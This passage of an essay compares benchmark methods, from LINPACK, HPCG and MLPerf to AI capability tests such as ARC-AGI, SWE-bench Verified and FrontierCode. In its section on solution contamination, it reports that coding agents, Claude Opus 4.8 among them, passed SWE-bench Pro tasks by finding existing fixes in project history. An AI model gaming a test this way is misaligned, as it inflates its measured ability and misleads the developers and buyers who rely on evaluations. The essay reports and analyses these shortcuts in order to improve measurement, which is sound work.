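The score is this count divided by the running time. The tester may choose n, and a larger n usually gives a higher score because the data grows with n² but the work grows with n³. The computer then does more arithmetic for each number it fetches, and the processors spend less time waiting for memory or for each other. In practice, memory capacity limits n. Similarly, testers choose how many copies to run in SPEC's throughput suites. Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite* lists the first CPU 2026 results, in which a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer scored 4.8 on the integer programs with four copies and a Dell server scored 1,270 with 768.

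The current leader is LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give its n as 37,647,359. The equations' coefficients fill about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes), at eight bytes each. Solving the equations takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's speed of 2,198 petaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 operations a second). The leader of the first list, the CM-5 at Los Alamos in the United States, performed 59.7 billion operations a second. The two speeds can be compared directly, without a linking factor, and LineShine is about 37 million times as fast.

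LINPACK's rules forbid algorithms that need fewer than about ⅔n³ operations, such as those using Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer multiplications than the usual way. Most of LINPACK's work consists of such products. The score divides the standard operation count by the running time, so if a tester used a method with 20% fewer operations and finished in 80% of the time, the score would rise by 25% even though the computer performed no more operations per second. The ban keeps the score a measure of the machine's arithmetic speed, but the score therefore doesn't reflect the benefit of better algorithms, which scientists would gladly use to solve their equations.

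Testers must also do the arithmetic with 64-bit numbers. A separate test, HPL-MxP, lets them do most of the calculation with shorter, less precise numbers and then correct the answer. On that test the American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s (16,700 petaflop/s), according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. This is nine times its LINPACK speed.

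### LINPACK and HPCG on the latest list

LINPACK's equations are dense: almost every unknown appears in every equation. In many scientific simulations, each point on a grid affects only its neighbours, so the equations are sparse. Nearly all their coefficients are zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves sparse equations by repeatedly improving an approximate answer. Its creators designed it to complement LINPACK and published the first ranking in 2014 (HPCG, 2025).

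HPCG uses most of the numbers it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition. Cache blocking can't help much, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver data. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak speed on LINPACK but 0.8% on HPCG.

The ten leading systems stayed the same between the June and November 2026 lists, as TOP500 (2026) reports. The scores below, in petaflop/s, are from June, in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026):

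| Computer | LINPACK | HPCG | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku is ninth on LINPACK but third on HPCG. Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but 12% slower on HPCG. Aurora has more than twice Fugaku's LINPACK score but about a third of its HPCG score. A laboratory that simulates the weather would choose badly among these machines if it relied on their LINPACK scores.

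LINPACK was a better guide to the speed of real programs in 1993 than it is now. Since then, designers have sped up arithmetic far more than access to memory. Memory access is now the main obstacle for many real programs, but LINPACK still mostly measures arithmetic. HPCG also tests a single kind of calculation, one that is especially demanding on memory. Most scientific programs probably fall somewhere between the two, so neither score alone can predict how fast a particular program will run.

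### What each strategy keeps and gives up

SPEC's method keeps the programs close to current software and removes those that compilers have come to optimize too well. However, it also breaks the record every few years, and scores from before and after a break can be linked only by an estimate. SPEC reduces this problem by writing its benchmarks in standard programming languages, so that old suites still run on new machines. Madhav and colleagues note that CPU 2000 is still in use for embedded systems. Someone could run it on a computer from 2026 and compare the result with one from 2000 without a linking factor. That would measure how much faster the new machine runs the software of 1999, with small data sets that now fit largely in its caches. Running CPU 2026 on a computer from 2000 is usually impossible, because the suite needs at least two gigabytes of memory for each copy of a program,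 more than most computers had then.

TOP500 has kept an unbroken series of 68 lists by ranking machines on LINPACK, a task that few users would now choose to represent their work. Replacing LINPACK would end the series, so the people who compile the list publish HPCG scores alongside the LINPACK scores. This is a sensible compromise, although LINPACK still determines the rank and not every owner runs both tests. In June 2026, the fifth-ranked machine, JUPITER Booster, had no HPCG score.

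The kinds of owners on the list can also change while the task stays constant. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this with AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. If their owners do not submit results, the list will still accurately record how fast its entrants solve dense systems of linear equations, but it will become a less complete record of the world's most powerful computers.

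## MLPerf and the speed of machine-learning systems

AI data centres, which may be drawing new hardware away from the TOP500 list, have their own speed tests, of which MLPerf is the main one. Its organisers fix the AI model and the required quality, so its scores measure the speed of chips and software, not how capable a model is.

### A consortium modelled on SPEC

Engineers and researchers from Google, Baidu, Intel, Stanford, Harvard and several other companies and universities started MLPerf in 2018. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains what earlier machine-learning benchmarks lacked. Baidu's DeepBench timed single operations such as matrix multiplication, which took little compute but poorly predicted how a whole model would behave. Fathom timed whole models but did not measure the accuracy of their output. Stanford's DAWNBench measured how long a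 system took to train a model to a set accuracy, but entrants could change the model, so a fast time might come from better hardware or from a better model.

MLPerf combined Fathom's range of tasks with DAWNBench's measure and SPEC's form of organisation, in which competitors agree on the rules. Mattson and colleagues say the success of SPEC and the TPC inspired them. David Patterson, one of Mattson's co-authors, also co-wrote the textbook that links results across SPEC's suites to show a 50,000-fold gain in performance.

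SPEC supplies source code that testers may not change. AI chips differ so much that code written for an Nvidia chip may not run on a Google chip. MLPerf therefore supplies a reference program that defines the work and lets entrants rewrite it, as long as the mathematics stays equivalent. The TPC's written specifications gave sellers a similar freedom. MLPerf has no overall score like the SPECmark. Mattson and colleagues argue that no set of weights would suit every user, and that an average means little when entrants can skip tests.

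### The time to reach a set quality

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output is good enough. One of the seven tests in the first round, version 0.5, was to train ResNet-50, a model that names the main object in a photograph. The system worked through 1.28 million labelled photographs in batches and adjusted the parameters after each batch. One pass through all the photographs is called an epoch. The clock started when the system first accessed the data and stopped when the model correctly named the main object in 74.9% of a separate set of 50,000 photographs.

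It would be simpler to count how many photographs the system processes per second, but this number, the throughput, can rise while the training gets worse. A large system needs large batches to keep all its chips busy, and a model typically learns less from each photograph when the batches are very large. In the first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs with batches of about 4,000 photographs but more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. Suppose that the larger batches also let a system process photographs 20% faster (the speeds here are invented):

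| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs per second | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| Epochs needed | 64 | 80 |
| Training time | 34.1 minutes | 35.6 minutes |

The large batches give higher throughput but take longer to produce an equally good model. Shorter, less precise numbers can have a similar effect. They speed up the arithmetic, but with some number formats the model never becomes as accurate as it would with more precise numbers. The loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs, so a brief test would miss it.

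For the same reason, the organisers set the target close to the best quality the model can reach. A lower target would save computing time, but it would reward methods that learn quickly at first and then stall. Accuracy also varies more from run to run early in training.

MLPerf's training times exclude some preparation. In the early rounds this included starting the system, converting the data to another file format and up to 20 minutes of setting up the model. These steps could take up most of a benchmark run that lasts minutes, though they are a trivial part of a training run that lasts weeks. The benchmark runs are short partly because public data sets are much smaller than companies' own. One early test trained a model to recommend films, using data that could fit in memory. The organisers planned to replace that data with a larger artificial set, since a real recommendation system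 puts far more strain on the hardware.

### Averaging runs that depend on chance

Two training runs on the same system can take quite different times. The parameters start at random values, the examples come in random order, and chips may add fractional numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. MLPerf's original rules therefore required five runs for tests with images and ten for the others. The organisers drop the fastest and the slowest run and average the rest. If five runs take 98, 100, 101, 105 and 120 minutes, the result is 102 minutes.

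Results still depend partly on chance. MLCommons estimates the error at very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others, so a 3% lead on a language test may be luck. It also adjusts results that reached the target in unusually few epochs. For example, if a run takes 40 minutes and 40 epochs, but the reference program needs 44 epochs with the same settings, the result becomes 44 minutes.

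### Who may change what

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Small changes to them can make a large difference to the training time. A company with thousands of spare chips could try many more combinations than a small company could, so the rules limit which hyperparameters entrants may change. Entrants may choose the batch size, as they may choose the problem size in LINPACK, because a system with a thousand chips needs larger batches than one with eight.

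During the review before results are published, a company may also copy a competitor's hyperparameters for a test and submit a new result, provided that it changes nothing else. This "hyperparameter borrowing" improved several results in the first two rounds. The copied settings worked best when the two systems were similar in size, but they sometimes worked even between different types of chip. The company that found the settings loses part of its advantage, but buyers benefit because they want to compare the systems rather than the skill of the people who tuned them.

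These limits apply in the closed division, where every entrant trains the prescribed model. In the open division, entrants may change the model or the training method but must use the same data. These changes go much further than the compiler tuning in SPEC's peak results. An open result can show that a new method works, but a reader can't tell how much of the speed comes from the hardware.

Each result also has an availability label. An "available" system must be on sale or for rent, and its maker must support the software for general use. The organisers added the second condition to discourage software that exists only for the benchmark. A "preview" system must become available within 60 days or by the next round, whichever is later, and the company must then enter it again. The "research" label covers prototypes and systems too large to count as available.

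### Four scenarios for inference

Inference means using a trained model, for example to translate a sentence. MLPerf has a separate suite for it, which Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, describe. A system's speed depends heavily on how the requests reach it, so the first version had four scenarios:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
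| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | Time within which 90% of answers arrive | Suggesting words as someone types |
| Multistream | A group at fixed intervals | Number of inputs per group that the system can handle | A car with several cameras |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Requests per second within a time limit | A translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs per second | Sorting a photo album |

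The time limit matters because chips work most efficiently on many inputs at once. Suppose a chip is most efficient when it processes 32 photographs together, and one arrives every millisecond. The first photograph would wait 31 milliseconds for the last, but the server scenario allows only 15 milliseconds for ResNet-50. The system must therefore use smaller, less efficient batches. At most 1% of answers may be late in the image tests, and at most 3% in translation.

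The limit affected some systems much more than others. Five systems entered translation in both the server and offline scenarios, and they handled 39% to 55% fewer requests in the server scenario. With ResNet-50 the loss ranged from 3% to 35%. A company choosing hardware for a website could easily pick the wrong system if it looked only at offline scores. The gap was still there in April 2026. According to Nvidia, a system with 288 of its chips produced 2.49 million tokens (pieces of text) a second offline with the language model DeepSeek-R1, but 1.56 million in the server scenario.

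To check that 99% of answers arrive in time, the test has to send enough requests. Reddi and colleagues treat this like the size of an opinion poll. If p is the share of answers that must be on time, they set a margin of error and calculate the number of requests as follows:

margin = (1 − p) / 20

requests = 2.576² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

The figure 2.576 corresponds to 99% confidence. With p = 0.99, the margin is 0.0005 and the test needs 262,742 requests, which the organisers rounded up to 270,336. With p = 0.90, it would need only 23,886. The server scenario also required five runs, of which the worst counted as the result.

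### Accuracy limits and shorter numbers

An inference system can run faster by storing the model's parameters as shorter numbers, for example with 8 bits each instead of 32. This is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy. Reddi and colleagues point out that losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost may be sensible for finding pictures of cats but is risky for detecting pedestrians. Most of the original tests therefore required at least 99% of the accuracy of the 32-bit model. ResNet-50 scores 76.46% with 32-bit numbers, so an entrant's version had to score at least 75.70%.

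Entrants may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy, but they may use a small set of examples from MLPerf to choose how to represent its numbers with fewer bits. Scores have risen a lot under these rules. In the April 2025 round, the median score on the language model Llama 2 70B was twice that of a year earlier, and the best was 3.3 times as high. AIwire (2025) attributes part of this gain to systems that calculate with 4-bit numbers and still meet the accuracy limit.

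### Tests for caching and other shortcuts

Real services often store answers and reuse them instead of running the model again. Google Translate, for instance, does not translate "I love you" afresh each time. MLPerf forbids reusing stored answers because the share of repeated requests varies greatly between services, and because a large system could store the answers to an entire benchmark data set. The rules also ban optimisations that rely on knowledge of the benchmark and would not work in practice.

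Many companies keep parts of their inference software secret, so reviewers can't always read the code to check. MLPerf's organisers wrote tests that look for suspicious behaviour instead:

- **Accuracy during the timed run.** The test software does not normally record answers while the clock is running, because this would slow the system down. In this test it records a random sample and compares them with the answers from a separate accuracy run. A system that produces quick nonsense when timed would fail.
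- **Repeated requests.** The software compares a run in which every request is different with one that contains repeats. If the second is significantly faster, the system is probably storing answers.
- **A different random seed.** The seed is a number that determines the supposedly random sequence of requests. A system that has prepared for the official sequence loses its advantage when the seed changes.
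- **A different data set.** Reviewers replace the official inputs and check whether speed and quality hold up.

The last three work like the disguised copies of 3DMark. Because every test uses the same prescribed model, they would not catch an optimisation that suits only that model, like the one in Intel's compiler that suited one of SPEC's programs. Reviewers have to judge such cases themselves.

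In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf published 166 of the results. Some entries missed the accuracy or time limits, and some entrants had misunderstood the rules. Reddi and colleagues do not describe any of this as deliberate cheating. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so about three engineers were enough to review the results.

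### Quality as a pass mark

In training, a system that brings ResNet-50 to 74.9% accuracy in ten minutes beats one that brings it to 76% in eleven, because systems only have to reach a set accuracy and get no credit for exceeding it. Likewise, a new chip that halves the time to train a prescribed language model does not make the resulting model any better.

The organisers can set a sensible pass mark because they have already run the reference program and know how good the model can get. They can also publish the test questions and answers without doing much harm. An entrant in the closed division must train the prescribed model on the prescribed data, and the code and training logs are public, so it would be hard to train on the answers unnoticed. For inference, MLPerf supplies the trained model. Such contamination is a far more serious problem in capability evaluation, because the company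 under test chooses the training data and usually keeps it secret.

MLPerf's success is therefore good evidence that rival companies can agree on how to time a known task. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on how to measure an unknown model's abilities, because MLPerf's organisers set the model's quality before the competition begins.

### Faster scores on the same chips

The first two training rounds took place six months apart, and the underlying hardware did not change. The fastest results for systems with 16 chips still improved by an average of 1.3 times, even though some of the tests had become harder. ResNet-50, for example, now had to reach 75.9% accuracy.

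The number of chips behind the fastest result in each test rose much more, by a factor of 5.5. Mattson and colleagues call this figure an average in their text but a maximum in a caption. Companies had learned to train one model on far more chips, helped by a new rule that allowed a training method better suited to large batches.

Mattson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from better benchmark code and rule changes. They believe companies also built many of the improvements into the software their customers receive, though they offer no measurements of this. Shanley had drawn a similar distinction for TPC-A's scores.

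### The rounds of 2026

MLPerf replaces its tests a few at a time, while SPEC replaces a whole suite at once. In November 2025, MLPerf replaced BERT, an early language model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 with newer models. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 entrants for that round. In June 2026, version 6.0 added two tests, and MLCommons (2026) reported record participation. Digital Applied (2026) counts 24 organisations and 95 systems using 13 different AI chips.

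The newest training round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. It added a newer recommendation model and a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, and dropped Llama 3.1 405B. The table combines the fastest times from June, as Nvidia lists them, with the November results in which Nvidia (2026) compares its new Vera Rubin system with the older GB300. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

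| Test | Fastest time, June | GPUs used | Vera Rubin's gain per GPU, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2.02 minutes | 8,192 | 2.0 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.07 minutes | 8,192 | (dropped) |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | (not yet in the suite) | | 1.4 times |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 0.40 minutes | 512 | 1.5 times |
| gpt-oss 20B | 7.43 minutes | 512 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.46 minutes | 1,024 | 1.6 times |
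| FLUX.1, image generation | 17.1 minutes | 512 | 1.5 times |
| DLRM, recommendations | 0.67 minutes (older model) | 64 | 1.4 times (newer model) |

Most AI systems use chips called graphics processors, or GPUs. The fastest time depends greatly on how many GPUs a company can assemble, and the largest entries in November used 10,240. That month, 1,024 GPUs in GB300 systems took 8.03 minutes on DeepSeek-V3. In June, eight times as many GPUs of that type had been only about four times as fast. Results with equal numbers of GPUs are therefore more useful to buyers comparing chips. With 1,024 GPUs, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes, about half as long as the GB300.

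The largest tests may be too short to reveal some harmful shortcuts. The Vera Rubin result amounts to about 71 hours of work for a single GPU, a tiny part of what it takes to train such a model from the start. MLPerf originally required models to reach a high quality because some of these shortcuts show up only late in training. A test that covers a short stretch of training protects less well against them, but few companies could afford a full run.

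None of the seven original training tests is still in the suite. Comparing a system from 2018 with one from 2026 would therefore require linking scores across several generations of tests, as textbooks do with SPEC's suites.

The newest inference round, also version 6.1, appeared in September 2026. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes a new test for models that look up documents before they answer and another for agents on small local devices. According to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) from the Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu, a 512-GPU cluster from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, led on DeepSeek-R1, while Nvidia led on gpt-oss 120B among both 72-GPU and 8-GPU systems. AMD's cluster had 78% more GPUs than Nvidia's 288-GPU GB300 and GB200 entries, so it would have to be more than 78% faster to lead per GPU.

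### Missing entrants and chosen results

MLPerf has many entrants but few chip makers. Nvidia's announcement for the November round names cloud companies, server makers and a university that entered with its chips. According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's website, 80% of closed-division entries used its hardware. In 2019, Reddi and colleagues had counted more than 100 organisations building inference chips. Even large chip makers skip some tests. In November, Google (2026) published ten training results on its own chips and on Nvidia's, but taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google had not entered the April inference round.

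Entries from companies that only assemble servers are still useful because they show whether others can reproduce a chip maker's result. Nine of AMD's partners entered the April inference round with its chips, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that their scores were within 4% of AMD's own. This is impressive, although AMD presumably wanted its partners to do well and may have helped them.

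Cost probably keeps some companies out. An entrant has to rewrite the reference program for its chips and tune it, and the largest training runs need thousands of GPUs. AMD's training entries each ran on a single server until June 2026, when it first submitted entries that used several connected servers (AMD, 2026). The organisers have tried to help smaller entrants by limiting hyperparameter tuning, letting entrants borrow each other's hyperparameters and making code public. Entrants may also submit results for a single test, which keeps the cost of entry low but lets companies publish only the results that flatter them.

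The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April inference results only partly comparable for this reason. Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and each emphasised its own strengths. Nvidia counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all its competitors combined, but a company can also raise its count by entering more tests. SPEC prevents companies from choosing their tests in this way by requiring them to run every program in a suite.

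Reddi and colleagues defend letting companies choose which tests to enter by pointing out that many AI chips are specialised. A chip for recognising images in a camera doesn't need to translate text. This argument is convincing for cameras and phones but less so for the GPUs that Nvidia and AMD sell for almost any AI task. Requiring those GPUs to complete the whole suite would make comparisons easier, but it might drive away companies that now enter only one or two tests.

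The companies that compete in MLPerf also help write it. An Nvidia employee co-chaired the group that built the text-to-video test for the April round, and people from Dell and AMD created another test, according to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. As at SPEC, the main safeguard is that competitors watch each other, which works less well when one company's chips are in most of the entries.

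### Benchmarks that run every night

MLCommons publishes MLPerf results in rounds several months apart, but AI software can change within days. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argues that results from a fixed date quickly become outdated. Nvidia's results support this. Software changes alone increased its inference performance up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds, and in November the company published faster training times from reruns that MLCommons had not verified.

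SemiAnalysis runs a competing benchmark, InferenceMAX, which tests inference every night with current software (Tom's Hardware, *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*). *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a renamed second version that runs continuously on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis runs the tests itself with popular open-source software instead of waiting for companies to enter, so a buyer can see roughly what that software achieves now, without months of tuning by the seller.

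SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* also says that participants in fixed benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, so their results do not reflect real performance. MLPerf's rules for available systems should exclude such software, but a company could satisfy them by officially supporting software that hardly any customer uses. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the argument because it is promoting an alternative, which has its own drawbacks. The software changes every night, so it is harder to tell whether a better score comes from the chip or the latest update, and competitors have no review period in which to object before a result appears.

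MLCommons has moved partly towards this model with MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that tests systems on long tasks by AI agents, such as programming. Companies can publish provisional results before peer review. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin did more than ten times as much work per watt as the GB300 with the language model Kimi K3. Vera Rubin produced about 410 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB300 about 37, with both delivering at least 50 tokens a second to each user. MLCommons had verified the GB300's result but not yet Vera Rubin's. The announcement opens with the tenfold gain, without qualification, and discloses the missing verification further down.

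## AI capability tests that have adopted parts of this model

The organisations that run capability evaluations have adopted some of the computer industry's defences, but no single test has them all.

### ARC-AGI's hidden tasks and yearly versions

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether AI systems can solve puzzles unlike any they have seen. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover what the controls do and what the aim is. A model scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players.

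ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, owns ARC-AGI and runs the official tests itself, whereas SPEC and the TPC leave testing to the sellers. The foundation publishes some tasks for practice and hides the rest. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports top scores only for hidden tasks, to reduce the risk of contamination.

Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the hidden tasks there. The developers agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. It therefore compares scores on hidden and public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, it accepts an outside submission only if the scores are within three percentage points of each other. This check uses the same logic as running a renamed copy of 3DMark, since a system that had memorised the public tasks would do worse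 on the hidden ones. The check would not detect memorisation if both sets had leaked.

ARC Prize also replaces its test about once a year, whereas even SPEC's shortest-lived suite lasted more than two years. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, the top score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in the same list tie at 98.5%, so it no longer separates the best models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Frequent replacement helps against leaks, but scores on grid puzzles and games have too little in common to measure progress over a decade.

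### One model with scores of 70% and 100%

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. The setups differ in what information the model can retain.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

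OpenAI argued that its products, ChatGPT and Codex, use the same two settings. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that official scores leave out settings specific to one provider so that the comparison is fair. Both arguments are reasonable, and from September ARC Prize published both kinds of result. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from Faisal and from the foundation's results list:

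| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The results list does not give the setup behind Claude's 97.7%, but the score is too high to have come from the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Claude's standard score as 79%. Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and trails it slightly when each model uses its own provider's setup.

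This arrangement closely resembles SPEC's base and peak results, but the gap between the two scores is much larger. Individual tuning usually added less than 10% in the first SPEC95 results, whereas the provider's setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 42% and nearly doubled Gemini's. SPEC's base result is the better guide for most customers, but here the provider's setup is closer to what customers experience, because a ChatGPT user gets OpenAI's memory settings without doing anything. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though a model may do badly on it because its developer trained it to work differently.

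Having two results also makes misleading comparisons easy. ARC Prize's list puts GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at nearly 100% in the same column, although only the first score used the standard setup. On that setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize published both GPT-6 scores the same day and said it was not calling the model AGI.

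ARC Prize's run rules are looser than SPEC's. It uses one run, while SPEC requires at least two. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra oddly scored higher with its reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%), and with only one run of each, readers can't tell how much of the gap is chance. ARC Prize also states that no run on the semi-private tasks may cost more than $10,000, but the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

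### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

ARC-AGI uses newly invented puzzles, while SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and its solution must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

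OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

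Some tests were too narrow. One task is to make a program read Python's type hints, labels that state what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad. One task describes a single fault, but its tests also check whether two others are fixed.

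The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The true ceiling may differ, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 usually solved.

The second problem was contamination. The projects' code is public, and developers commonly train models on it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

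The two faults made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model can thus pass a test that rejects sensible answers because it has seen the official one. Database sellers also prepared answers to TPC-D in advance, but they did so deliberately, and reviewers could see the stored tables. An AI developer may train a model on test answers by accident and have no list of the ones it remembers.

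OpenAI's evidence convincingly shows that contamination exists, but not how many points any model gained from it. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and uses 484 of its tasks. SPEC can stop accepting results for an old suite, whereas OpenAI could only stop publishing its own results and recommend that others do the same.

### Looking up the answer during the test

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which it had found less contamination. But a model that has never seen an answer can still find it during the test, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls "solution contamination". Its example is an agent that finds the future fix in a project's stored history, which a programmer working on a new bug could not do.

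Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined the records of agents taking SWE-bench Pro. It found that 63% of the successful solutions by one model, Claude Opus 4.8, came from finding the existing fix. Cursor then hid the project history and restricted internet access:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude had found the fix for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. The number of fixes a model looked up would greatly exaggerate how much it depended on them, but ignoring the lookups would overstate its ability. Cursor had little commercial reason to invent the result, because the score of its own model, Composer, fell even more.

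Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they complete through a computer's command line. Anyone submitting results to its version 2.0 leaderboard must supply a record of every successful attempt, which serves some of the same purposes as the TPC's full disclosure report. An attempt scores zero if the agent found the solution online.

### FrontierCode, a coding test that a competitor runs

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched its own benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026. It tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Cognition keeps the tasks secret so that they don't end up in models' training data.

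A solution scores zero unless it meets every criterion that the maintainer considers essential. If it does, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets. Software tests check some criteria, and an AI model judges others, such as readability. Each task's writers also try to cheat it with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution unlike their original one to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it. SWE-bench Verified would have benefited from these last two checks.

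FrontierCode still rejects some programs that work. One task requires that a single function print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used that function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer may well refuse such code, but another good programmer might accept it, so the score partly measures agreement with one maintainer's standards. SPEC doesn't have this problem when it checks a program's output.

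Cognition also sells models that compete on the test. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that its new model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Less than seven weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and stricter grading. The scores below are five of the eight that it published for both versions:

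| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | New score as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Cognition deserves credit for publishing this, though the company may have tuned SWE-2 to the first set of tasks. An outside test suggests that SWE-2 may instead be weaker on difficult work, which the easier tests did not reveal. In the September announcement, SWE-2 scored 92.8% to Fable 5.1's 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 27.3% to Fable 5.1's 55.8% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

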